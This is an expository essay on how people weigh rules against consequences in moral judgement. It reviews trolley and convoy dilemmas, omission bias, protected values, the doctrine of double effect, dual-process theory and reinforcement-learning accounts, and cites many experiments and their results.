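# How people combine consequences and rules in moral judgement, and how moral rules are learned and vary by culture

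## Rules, consequences and the dilemmas used to study them

Moral judgement means judging acts as right, wrong, permitted or required. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how people ought to judge. Psychologists, and more recently computer scientists, study how people do judge, mostly by describing an act to many people and asking whether it is wrong. The answers depend on what the act brings about (who dies, who gets hurt, who benefits) and on whether it breaks a moral rule, such as a rule against killing, lying or breaking promises. In daily life, consequences and rules usually support the same judgement, because most forbidden acts are also harmful. Researchers therefore look for cases in which they support different judgements.

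The best-known cases involve a runaway trolley, or tram. The philosopher Philippa Foot invented the story in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), and Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) discussed the two versions that most experiments now use. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it. Psychologists use the term "sacrificial dilemma" for any story in which harming one or a few people would save more.

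The death toll is the same in both versions. Yet Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch, while everyone she asked about the footbridge case said that pushing the man would be wrong. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) gave both cases to 94 English adults, who favoured the sacrifice more in the switch case than in the footbridge case.

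Emma Levine studied a more ordinary dilemma, about lying, in *Community standards of deception* (2022). She asked participants whether a manager may lie to an employee who asks for news of a reorganisation on a Friday afternoon, when the manager knows that the company will lay the employee off within a month. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, just under 23% said yes. When the story added that the employee was getting married the next day, this rose to 52%. The rule against lying is the same in both versions, so the harm of telling the truth must account for the change.

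Levine argues that people accept a lie when the truth would cause "unnecessary harm", meaning that it would hurt now and be of little use later. *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy* (Jensen, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports figures from Levine's earlier work that fit this explanation. When the truth would hurt and have no lasting value, 66.7% of participants thought lying was more moral than honesty. When the truth would hurt but be useful, 89.1% preferred honesty. Even when the truth would do neither much harm nor much good, 81% still preferred it.

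### Patterns of judgement and theories of what is right

People make a consequence-based judgement when they judge an act by the good and bad it brings about, and a rule-based judgement when they judge it by whether it keeps or breaks a moral rule. Much of the literature calls the first "utilitarian" or "consequentialist" and the second "deontological", from the Greek word for duty. *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought* (Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017) describes the difference in terms of what a person has to work out. To give a rule-based answer to a dilemma, a person needs a norm that they already hold and that the dilemma brings to mind, such as "thou shalt not kill". To give a consequence-based answer, they have to compare what would follow from each course of action and draw a new conclusion for that case.

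The same person can consider both rules and consequences. Elqayam and colleagues give the example of someone in Amsterdam in 1944 who is hiding a Jewish neighbour's child when an SS officer comes to the door. Immanuel Kant held that the duty of honesty has no exceptions. Most people think one should obviously lie to the officer, but many of them would still call honesty a moral rule.

In philosophy, though, the borrowed labels name theories of what makes acts right. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that brings about the most good (*Deontological Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007), and utilitarians are consequentialists who identify the good with happiness or welfare. Deontologists hold that good effects cannot justify certain choices. On familiar versions of this view, a person may not commit a murder even to prevent several murders by others.

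A person can give a "utilitarian" answer without being a utilitarian. Thomson approved of throwing the switch, which experimenters score as the utilitarian answer, but her principle was that "rights trump utilities", so saving five people is not enough to justify killing one. She argued that the bystander may act because he shifts an existing threat onto fewer people by means that infringe nobody's rights. On her account, turning a trolley onto a side track wrongs no one if it happens to miss the workman, but pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. An experimenter would record one utilitarian and one deontological answer from her, although both came from a single theory of rights.

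People's judgements also differ from simple consequentialism on whether an act is permitted or required. Under simple consequentialism, whatever produces the most good is required and everything else is forbidden, so no act is merely permitted. Thomson asked people about another version in which the trolley's driver has to choose. Everybody agreed that the driver may turn the trolley, but only some said that he must. The others accepted the option that saves the most lives but rejected the theory's claim that it is required.

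### Acting and not acting

A bystander who throws the switch kills one person, while a bystander who does nothing lets five die. Foot thought this kind of difference mattered because negative duties, not to injure others, are stricter than positive duties, to help them. Foot compared the driver of a runaway tram with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by having an innocent man executed. The driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few people as possible. The judge would be injuring one person in order to help others, which is much harder to justify.

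Thomson moved the choice from the driver to a bystander to challenge Foot's explanation. The bystander would kill nobody by doing nothing, yet it still seems that he may turn the trolley. This does not show that killing and letting die are morally equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a variant by Frances Kamm with five people on each track. If the difference between killing and letting die did not matter, the bystander could either throw the switch or leave it alone, but clearly he must leave it alone.

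People can also do harm without moving, as in Foot's example of an actor who spoils a performance by staying at home. And they can allow harm by acting, as when a benefactor telephones a lawyer to cancel a payment and so lets a child starve, though philosophers dispute how to classify such cases. The trolley stories obscure this difference between doing harm and moving, because the person who does harm in them is always the person who moves.

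Psychologists use the term omission bias for judging harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. The word "bias" suggests a mistake, but whether it is one is disputed. James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people struggle to see a moral difference between the two men, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan replied that this inference assumes moral factors add up, so that a factor that matters in any case must make a difference in every matched pair of cases. The factors may instead multiply or combine in some other way. This is a problem for measurement as well as for ethics, because a weight that a researcher estimates from trolley stories may not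 apply to other cases, such as Rachels's.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Under the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. Scholars trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The usual illustration is a pair of bomber pilots, one who bombs civilians to break the enemy's will and another who bombs a weapons factory knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Only the attack on the factory can be permissible under the doctrine.

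Traditional statements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out, impose four conditions:

- the act is good or neutral in itself;
- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not what produces the good one;
- the good is weighty enough to justify the harm.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. They did not intend to kill anyone, but they were still murderers, because earning a living does not justify killing customers. So a person who applies the doctrine still has to weigh outcomes, even when the harm is only a side effect.

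To test whether the agent uses the victim, Thomson asked what would happen if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The five would still survive in the switch case, but they would die in the footbridge case because the plan depends on the heavy man's body. Although this test sorts the two cases correctly, Thomson did not think it solved the problem. She imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would reach them from behind if the one workman's body did not stop it. The plan then depends on his body too. Some people feel more uneasy about this version, but Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track made a major moral difference.

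Some researchers take the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases as evidence that ordinary people implicitly follow a principle like double effect. But Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. If a man diverted a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman, many people would be inclined to say that he meant the workman to die, although the death plays the same causal role as in the switch case. If disapproval comes first, it partly determines whether people call the death a means or a side effect, so that label cannot fully explain their disapproval.

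### Judging an act and choosing it

Some experimenters ask whether an act is acceptable, and others ask participants whether they would do it. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) asked 240 students both questions about each of 15 moral dilemmas. The students called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time but said they would carry it out 51% of the time, so some said they would do what they had judged unacceptable.

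The gap between approval of the sacrifice and willingness to make it depended on who the victim was. When the victim was a stranger, participants called the sacrifice acceptable in 50% of answers and endorsed making it in 58%. When the victim was a parent, child or sibling, the figures were 38% and 30%. Closeness to the victim lowered approval by 12 percentage points and willingness to act by 28.

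Small changes in wording also affect people's answers. When Jiang and Harvey asked participants how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable, instead of asking for their own view, the gap reversed, and participants rated the act's acceptability to others higher than their own likelihood of performing it. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024), adding the full story to a bare dilemma made people choose the sacrifice more often but did not change how acceptable they judged it to be.

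What people say they would do may also differ from what they do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), participants had to give an electric shock to one mouse or let five other mice receive it. They did not know the shock was fake. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict their decisions. In a later experiment, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 438 participants could let two people receive a real, painful shock or shock a third person instead. This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour. The later experiment is closer to the hypothetical dilemmas, so it should probably count for more, though a painful shock is still much less serious than a death. Unlike in the hypothetical dilemmas, it made no difference in this experiment whether participants had to act up close or from a distance.

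### Mixed theories and the limits of a single answer

Philosophers have long proposed theories that combine rules with consequences. In 1930 W. D. Ross imagined a choice between keeping a promise, which would do 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it to do 1,001 units of good for someone else. He thought one should keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

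Agrawal and Danks use Ross's example in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* to introduce rule consequentialism. Its best-known form, rule utilitarianism, holds that an act is right if it follows a rule whose general adoption would do the most good. Critics reply that this either tells people to obey a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good, or adds so many exceptions that the rule has no effect. R. M. Hare proposed two levels of moral thinking, in which people should mostly rely on simple, intuitive rules but reason critically about consequences when the rules conflict or the case is very unusual. He thought the details of how best to combine the two were a question for psychology. Threshold deontologists hold that a rule binds until the consequences of keeping it become bad enough. On such a view, one may not torture an innocent person to save two lives, but may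 do so to save a thousand.

Suppose a psychologist wants to know how a person combines rules and consequences, and asks only whether it is acceptable to push the man off the footbridge. The person says no. She may think that killing is never permissible, or she may be willing to push him to save a hundred people but not five. She may doubt that one body would stop a trolley. Or she may simply be reluctant to intervene, since in the standard dilemmas the answer that saves more people is also the one that requires action, as Elqayam and colleagues and *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) both point out. Her answer also doesn't show whether she felt immediate revulsion or thought the matter through, which researchers have tried to find out with brain scans and response times.

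Someone who gives the same answer as a deontologist may still be thinking about consequences. Jensen and colleagues found that people judge someone who tells the truth without checking how it will affect others to be more ethical than someone who checks first. This preference weakened when it was certain that checking would not lead to a harmful lie. Jensen and colleagues conclude that people value unconditional honesty because it prevents the worst lies, even though it also rules out some kind lies. This is close to how a rule utilitarian reasons.

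Varying the numbers in a dilemma can show that a person does not treat a rule as absolute, as when someone refuses to push a person to save five but would do so to save a thousand. But some theories would remain indistinguishable however many such questions were asked. In one version of threshold deontology, the benefit needed to justify breaking a rule rises with the seriousness of the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology notes that this version may give the same verdict in every case as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to harm the agent personally does. Varied questions can still reveal how large a benefit people require before they would break a given rule.

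## How a moral rule changes the weight given to outcomes

Some people say that no benefit would be large enough to justify breaking a particular rule. Psychologists say these people have a protected value, and identify them by describing an act, such as causing the extinction of fish species, and offering three replies: I do not object; it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough; it is not acceptable however great the benefits. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that such values come from moral rules about actions. On this view, people care about what they themselves take part in, and not only about the results.

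*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports that people who treat forests as a protected value say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would change neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour. They also tend to say that destroying a small forest is just as bad as destroying a large one. This is low quantity sensitivity, which means that their judgement changes little when the amount of harm changes. Proposals to trade a protected value often make people angry. Lim and Baron found that the values people protect vary between countries.

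The psychologist Philip Tetlock's account of "sacred values" puts more stress on the community, which treats some things as too special to compare with money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who could either pay to save a child's life or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants condemned an administrator who chose the other needs. They also thought less of one who saved the child after long deliberation than of one who did so at once. They were much more forgiving when the administrator had to choose between two dying children. So they objected more to weighing a life against money than to weighing options in general.

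Taken literally, a value that no gain can outweigh is infinite, and Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that this idea is coherent. Infinite values also cause problems for public decisions because, as Baron and Leshner point out, if one survey respondent puts an infinite value on a forest, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. Nobody could live by such a value either, since a person who refused to trade any risk to life for money would never cross a street to pick up a large cheque.

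### The food convoy

Many dilemmas set one kind of good against another, but *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) used dilemmas in which you must harm some of a thing to save more of it. In one, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine when you learn of a second, larger camp. Sending the convoy there instead would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die.

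In *MoralDM*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues describe a computer program that models moral decisions. They report that standard utility theory fails to predict how participants answered any of the 12 scenarios in Ritov and Baron's paper. One is the convoy scenario, in which someone who only counted deaths would divert the convoy. In another, moving road-safety funds to a different area would save 200 lives a year there and lose 50 in the first area, but most participants left the funds where they were.

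Ritov and Baron also measured how much harm a person would cause to prevent a greater harm. In one scenario, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but kill 2 species downstream. They asked participants for the largest number of downstream extinctions at which they would still open the dam. Dividing the answer by 20 gives a score between 0 and 1, so a participant who would accept 10 extinctions scores 0.5. Some would not cause even one extinction to prevent 20. On average, people with a protected value for fish species gave lower limits than people without one.

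Omission bias helps to explain how a person can hold human life as a protected value and still let 1,000 people die. If the rule is "do not cause deaths", diverting the convoy breaks it, but leaving the convoy alone does not, even though the 1,000 deaths are still bad. Ritov and Baron found in three experiments that people with protected values showed more omission bias, as one would expect if those values are rules about acts.

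Few people have a rule against letting deaths happen. Baron and Ritov (2009), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, argue that this is because such a rule would create endless obligations. People can obey a ban on killing by doing nothing, but they could never finish preventing deaths.

Omission bias also appears in judgements of other people. Participants think that poisoning someone is worse than withholding the antidote from someone already poisoned, even when the intentions and the outcome are the same. *The omission strategy* proposes that people choose omissions because others condemn omissions less than acts. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average difference between acts and omissions of 0.45 standard deviations. The difference was larger for blame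 and wrongness than for decisions, which fits that proposal. However, the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), and some of their tests suggested that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

Protected values can favour action as well as inaction. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave people environmental scenarios and found that those with protected values preferred to act. These participants more often felt obliged to protect the environment than forbidden to harm it. So a protected value can make a person more or less willing to intervene, depending on whether the rule behind it is a duty or a prohibition.

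Some participants may also have left the convoy alone because it was already on its way to the first camp and they felt that the people there had a claim to the food. Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, discuss a suggestion by Prentice and Koehler that what looks like omission bias is sometimes a preference for whatever is normal. In the convoy story, doing nothing is also the normal course of events, so the story cannot separate the two explanations. The same problem arises in hospitals. Ritov and Garcia (2022) argue that doctors see moving a ventilator from one patient to another as an act, and leaving it in place as an omission. They expected doctors to be more reluctant to move it once they knew the first patient's name.

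### Throwing a bomb or throwing a person

Whether people accept killing one person to save more also depends on how the harm comes about. In *Throwing a bomb on a person versus throwing a person on a bomb*, Waldmann and Dieterich (2007) asked participants about a bomb that is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. In one version, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb, which would kill only that guest. Participants were more willing to accept throwing the bomb, although either act would kill one person and save nine.

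Waldmann and Dieterich explain this by whether the act redirects the threat, as throwing the bomb does, or moves a victim, as throwing the guest does. When people think about redirecting a threat, they compare the places it could go, and so weigh nine deaths against one. When they think about moving a victim, they compare what happens to that person with and without the act, and pay less attention to the other nine. Waldmann and Dieterich call this "intervention myopia".

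The doctrine of double effect predicts the same pattern for a different reason. If the patio were empty, throwing the bomb there would still save the nine, so the death on the patio is a side effect. The other plan works only if the guest's body absorbs the blast, so the guest's death is a means of saving them. The two bomb cases therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

Thomson's looping track comes closer to separating the two explanations, because the bystander redirects the threat but needs the workman's body to stop it. People should accept this about as readily as the switch case if they care about what the act is done to, but less readily if they care whether the death is a means. Some people's unease about the loop therefore favours double effect, though Thomson saw no major difference between the two cases.

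To test the opposite combination, suppose the nine guests are sitting on a turntable, and turning it would carry them away from the bomb but carry a tenth guest towards it. The tenth guest's death would be a side effect, so double effect could permit it. But the act moves the potential victims rather than the bomb, so Waldmann and Dieterich's account predicts that people would be reluctant to turn it. Both factors may well affect people's judgements, in which case neither explanation is complete.

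### Whether protected values make people blind to numbers

If people with protected values ignored numbers, the way an experimenter asks about those numbers should matter little. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 students the convoy, the dam and a similar dilemma about forests. Half answered Ritov and Baron's questions about whether they would act and the most harm they would accept. The other half answered a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would open the dam if it killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species.

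With Ritov and Baron's questions, students who had more protected values accepted less harm (a correlation of −0.57). With the series of questions, they accepted more (a correlation of 0.38). The convoy results went in the same directions, but the differences were not statistically reliable because most students had a protected value about the convoy, which left few for comparison.

Bartels and Medin think the questions directed attention to different things. "Would you open the dam?" makes people think about whether to do harm at all. A series of numbers suggests that some trade-off is expected, so people think about how to get the best result. People with protected values care more about the fish, so they react more strongly both to the thought of killing them and to the chance of saving them. Bartels and Medin compare such people to the owner of an heirloom, who may not want to sell it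 at any price but, having decided to sell, may insist on the best price out of respect for it.

Baron pointed out to the researchers that a student who answers yes to every question gets the highest score for quantity sensitivity, and one who always answers no gets the lowest, though neither has changed an answer in response to a number. The reversal therefore shows that people with protected values will sometimes do harm to prevent more harm, but it is weaker evidence that they pay close attention to the amount of harm.

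Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, made the rule or the consequences more noticeable within the story. He gave 71 students 14 sacrificial dilemmas. Some were standard stories with five other people to save, some added a vivid description of the harmful act, such as a baby struggling to breathe, and the rest had 19 other people to save. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to make the sacrifice averaged 0.45 for the standard stories, 0.37 for the vivid ones and 0.54 when more lives were at stake. Students who agreed more strongly with rules such as "one should never psychologically or physically harm another person" were less willing to make the sacrifice.

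The averages combine dilemmas with very different results. Describing a hostage's screams reduced willingness to kill the hostage from 0.53 to 0.19, but a vivid description of the footbridge death did not reduce willingness to push the man, which was already very low. Saving more people increased willingness, but the kind of harm had a much larger effect. Even with 19 people to save, willingness in the footbridge case reached only 0.27, compared with 0.73 in the standard switch case.

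Bartels then tested whether people judge options differently when they see them singly or side by side. He asked 48 students to rate government administrators' decisions from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 8 (strongly approve). In one story, 600 children will die of a disease unless an administrator orders a vaccine that will kill 480 of them. When students judged one decision at a time, those with a protected value against this kind of harm gave vaccinating an average rating of 2.2 and not vaccinating 3.6. About two months later, 32 of the students returned and rated both decisions together. This time, those with the protected value gave vaccinating an average of 5.2 and not vaccinating 3.6.

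Across all seven problems, students who judged one decision at a time rated harmful but beneficial acts 4.30 when they had a protected value and 5.39 when they did not. When students compared the act and the omission side by side, they preferred the act in every problem, and protected values no longer reliably affected that preference.

This is good evidence that protected values do not stop people from taking numbers into account. Students already had both death tolls from the story when they judged the decisions one at a time, so the new format added no facts and only put the alternative next to the act. But the group was small, and every student made the separate judgements first, so the earlier session could have influenced the later one.

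People also give up some protected values when they think harder about them. Baron and Leshner asked 50 students about 13 acts, and in 57% of answers the students said the act was unacceptable however great the benefit. When asked to imagine a benefit that would justify the act, they could think of one in about half of these cases, but they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute refusals. In later experiments, people were less likely to treat a value as absolute when the harm was small or improbable. People who reject an act "no matter how great the benefits" therefore seem to be partly overstating their view, with a large and certain harm in mind.

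### Rules that other considerations can outweigh

In *Deontological Coherence* (2016), Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell developed a theory that fits much of this evidence. They think ordinary moral reasoning starts from rights and duties, which carry a lot of weight but are not absolute. A person considers these together with the likely outcomes, their feelings and their beliefs about the facts, and settles on the judgement that fits best with all of them. Reaching a judgement can also change what the person believes. Someone who decides to leave the convoy alone might, for example, come to doubt that it would have reached the second camp in time.

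An experiment by Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon (2006), which Bartels describes, supports the idea that people can still accept a moral rule when they think the consequences outweigh it. Participants read that billions of people would die from a virus unless someone pushed a man to his death. 68% said that pushing him would break a moral rule, but only 24% said that it would be wrong, all things considered, so many must have thought that the act broke a rule but was not wrong overall.

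The legal philosopher Charles Fried would not have accepted that this makes rules a matter of weight. He argued that ordinary ideas of right and wrong stop applying in a catastrophe, so we can't infer anything about ordinary cases from exceptions for catastrophes. But in Bartels's dilemmas, raising the number of other people who could be saved from 5 to 19 changed the average answer, and 19 deaths fall far short of a catastrophe of that kind. That result fits a theory of weights better than one of absolute rules with an exception for catastrophes, though it would also fit absolute rules if each person had a fixed threshold for breaking them and the thresholds differed.

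A more serious problem is that Holyoak and Powell's theory can explain almost any answer. If a person refuses to divert the convoy, a researcher can conclude that the rule had more weight, and if the person agrees, that the outcome did. Researchers can test this part of the theory only if they estimate the weights before asking for the judgement. The idea that judgements change beliefs is easier to test, but the evidence is mixed. Bartels found that students who approved of a decision usually denied that it broke a rule, as the theory predicts. But as Bartels acknowledges, the students may have been expressing the same feeling in both answers. And contrary to the prediction, most of Nichols and Mallon's participants admitted that pushing the man broke a rule, even though few thought it wrong.

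### Following rules when consequences are hard to foresee

Refusing to calculate is not always a mistake, because a simple rule may lead to better results than a calculation based on bad guesses. Will Bennis, Medin and Bartels argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules* (2010) that weighing costs and benefits works well only if a person knows the options, the possible results of each and how likely they are. Experimenters simply tell participants these things. They even tell readers of the convoy story that airplanes cannot be used, to stop them from looking for another way to feed both camps. An aid worker in a real famine would not know that exactly 100 people would die, and might reasonably distrust anyone who claimed to.

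Some utilitarians have long held a similar view. Baron and Leshner explain that people may do better never to break a rule if they are bad at recognising the rare cases in which breaking it would help. Their example is terrorism. Most political terrorists believe they are serving a greater good, but in hindsight almost none were right, so someone who feels sure that an act of terrorism is justified should suspect that they are mistaken.

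Max Bazerman and Joshua Greene replied to Bennis and colleagues that these reasons are themselves about consequences, because a careful cost-benefit analysis can include the risk of error and the value of being trusted to keep a rule. This is a fair point about how people ought to decide, but it does not show that people who follow rules have done such an analysis.

Uncertainty also cannot explain why people with protected values refuse to buy shares in a logging company even when told that the purchase will have no effect. And in the convoy dilemma, uncertainty applies to both choices. An aid worker who doubts that exactly 100 people will die in the first camp should also doubt that exactly 1,000 will die in the second. Unless there is reason to think that one estimate is much less reliable than the other, doubt about the numbers is no reason to leave the convoy on its original route.

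## Whether one mental process or two does the weighing

Someone who hears the convoy story may be reluctant to cause 100 deaths but also want to save 1,000 people. Psychologists disagree about how the mind produces these two responses and chooses between them. Joshua Greene thinks emotion supports the rule and reasoning supports the better outcome. Fiery Cushman thinks people learn the value of acts and the value of outcomes in different ways. Other researchers think a single process compares the options, as it would in any other choice.

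### Emotion and reasoning

According to Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of pushing a man off a bridge to save five others sets off a fast, automatic emotional response against doing it. Slower, more effortful reasoning compares five deaths with one and supports pushing. Most people say no because the emotional response is strong, and anyone who says yes has to overcome it. The thought of throwing a switch arouses much less emotion, so reasoning usually determines the answer. Patil and colleagues (2021) point out that the two processes work independently, so a person can be horrified by an act and also reason carefully about it.

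Greene and colleagues (2001) tested the theory with brain scans in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. In each of two experiments, nine students judged 60 dilemmas, some of them non-moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the act would seriously injure particular people and did not just redirect an existing threat. Pushing the man and taking one patient's organs to save five others counted as personal, while throwing the switch and keeping the money from a lost wallet counted as impersonal.

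Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory, which holds information in mind during reasoning. In the second experiment, participants also took longer to call a personal act appropriate than to call it inappropriate, but the other dilemmas showed no such difference. Greene and colleagues compared this to the delay when people try to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. To check whether people are simply slow to give unusual answers, they also looked at personal acts that most participants approved of, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find and kill a group of people in hiding. Participants were slow to approve of these acts too.

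The response-time result did not hold when McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data. They found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved of the act. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene accepted that this overturned the original interpretation of the response times, but argued that later evidence supported the dual-process theory.

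The brain scans are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) points out that the scans compare types of dilemma, not types of answer, so they do not show that different brain areas are active when people say yes and when they say no. Killing someone by hand also differs from keeping a stranger's money in many ways besides the emotion it arouses.

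Brain scans cannot show that activity in an area causes a judgement, so in 2008 Greene and colleagues tried to interfere with reasoning directly. Participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and responding whenever a 5 appeared, according to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*. The extra task slowed the 82 students' consequence-based answers but not their rule-based ones. The researchers had also expected it to reduce the number of consequence-based answers, but it did not.

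Later attempts to interfere with reasoning have had mixed results. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), 543 people who had to answer quickly gave consequence-based answers 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for 559 people who had to wait. The difference was not statistically significant, and was in the opposite direction to what the theory predicts. Across 68 studies with 14,003 participants, which used memory tasks, time limits, tiredness or instructions to think carefully, the average effect is in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. The same is true for personal dilemmas alone, where the effect should be clearest.

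It is also unclear whether people who reason better give more consequence-based answers. People with more working memory capacity tend to, but Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found no relation between intelligence and such answers among 675 participants (a correlation of −0.02).

Better evidence for a separate emotional response comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that helps bring emotion into decisions. They accept the sacrifice in personal dilemmas more often than other people do, but not in impersonal ones.

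### Whether the rule comes first

Many psychologists take Greene's theory to mean that people start with an emotional "no" and sometimes correct it. On that view, consequence-based answers should be slower because they need an extra step. Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay noticed that the usual test of this is flawed, because people are slower to give any answer that is unusual for them. Someone who rejects nine sacrifices out of ten will probably be slow to accept the other one, even if they aren't correcting an initial "no".

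A fair test needs cases where the person is equally likely to say yes or no. Baron and Gürçay found such cases in data from 26 experiments by using the Rasch model, a method from educational testing. It gives each person a score for how readily they accept sacrifices, and each dilemma a score for how hard its sacrifice is to accept. When the two scores are equal, each answer has a predicted probability of one half. At that point, the estimated effect of the type of answer on response time was 0.0008 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval −0.017 to 0.019), which is practically zero.

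Baron and Gürçay found that people who accepted more sacrifices took longer over both kinds of answer. Consequence-based answers are therefore slower on average partly because slower people give more of them. Their argument would also explain why, without the digit task in the 2008 study, only participants who rarely gave consequence-based answers were slower to give them.

Greene never said that reasoning waits for the emotional response to finish. But Baron and Gürçay argue that if both processes start together and the emotional one gains strength faster, consequence-based answers should still be slower at the halfway point. Their result therefore counts against this version of his theory too.

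If people correct a first impulse to follow a rule, their hand movements may show it. *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* (2013) tracked participants' mouse pointers as they chose between two answers on a screen. If such corrections were common, pointers should often have headed for the rule-based answer before turning towards the other one. They switched in that direction no more often than in reverse, and Gürçay and Baron later found the same.

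People who give rule-based answers also seem to notice the consequences without much effort. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) asked participants to judge dilemmas while remembering a pattern of dots. The rule and the outcome supported different answers in some dilemmas and the same answer in others. Participants were less confident when the two conflicted, even if they followed the rule, and the memory task did not weaken this effect. Białek and De Neys concluded that both the rule and the better outcome come to mind intuitively.

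In one of their experiments, the memory task did reduce consequence-based answers to the conflicting dilemmas, from 87% to 74%. But nearly all of the drop came from two of the four dilemmas, and an experiment using only those two would have strongly supported Greene. Answers to the trolley dilemma did not change.

Bago and De Neys (2019) had participants answer each dilemma twice, first under time pressure while remembering a pattern, and then with time to think. Most participants whose final answer was based on consequences had given the same answer the first time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need careful reasoning to reach such an answer, although some participants may have reasoned even under time pressure.

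### Learned values and predicted outcomes

A more basic problem with contrasting emotion and reasoning is that both need information and motivation. A person who feels worse about pushing a man than about throwing a switch must have taken in information about how the death comes about. And knowing that five is more than one does not move anyone to act unless they care about the five people.

Cushman's 2013 theory avoids this problem by borrowing from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. In model-free learning, a learner stores a value for each act in each kind of situation and adjusts it after seeing the result:

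new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Suppose a girl pushes other children three times, and each time the crying and scolding that follow are worth −8 to her. Pushing starts with a value of 0, and her learning rate is one half. After the first push the value is 0 + ½ × (−8 − 0) = −4. After the second it is −6, and after the third −7. She can forget all three incidents and still dislike the idea of pushing, because she has stored only the value, not the reasons for it.

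In model-based learning, the learner stores what each act leads to and how good or bad each result is, and calculates an act's value when the choice comes up. Suppose the girl grows up and counts each death as −1. On the footbridge, pushing the man is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −5. If she hears that his body has only an even chance of stopping the trolley, pushing becomes worth −1 − (½ × 5) = −3.5. Her model-free value for pushing stays at −7 because she has not pushed anyone again.

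Now suppose that her judgement is a weighted average of the two kinds of value, that doing nothing has a model-free value of 0, and that the man's body is certain to stop the trolley. She will approve of pushing him only if the model-based values have a weight above about 0.64. With 100 people on the track instead of five, a weight of 0.07 is enough. The numbers are invented, and the theory does not specify how bad a scolding is compared with a death. But the example shows how someone can have a strong aversion to an act and still respond to the number of lives at stake.

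According to the theory, people also have no learned aversion to throwing a railway switch, because few have ever been punished for it. Learned values attach mainly to acts, which would explain why people condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions. The same kind of learning can apply to plans. Using the heavy man's body to stop the trolley requires the intermediate goal "harm this man", and goals like that have usually ended badly. Throwing the switch requires only the goal "divert the trolley".

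Cushman and colleagues found support for the theory by asking people to do things that looked violent but were harmless, such as shooting an experimenter with a fake gun. Participants' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, and did so more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements that did not look violent. They knew nobody would get hurt, and watching should have made them think of injury just as much, so they seem to have been reacting to the act itself.

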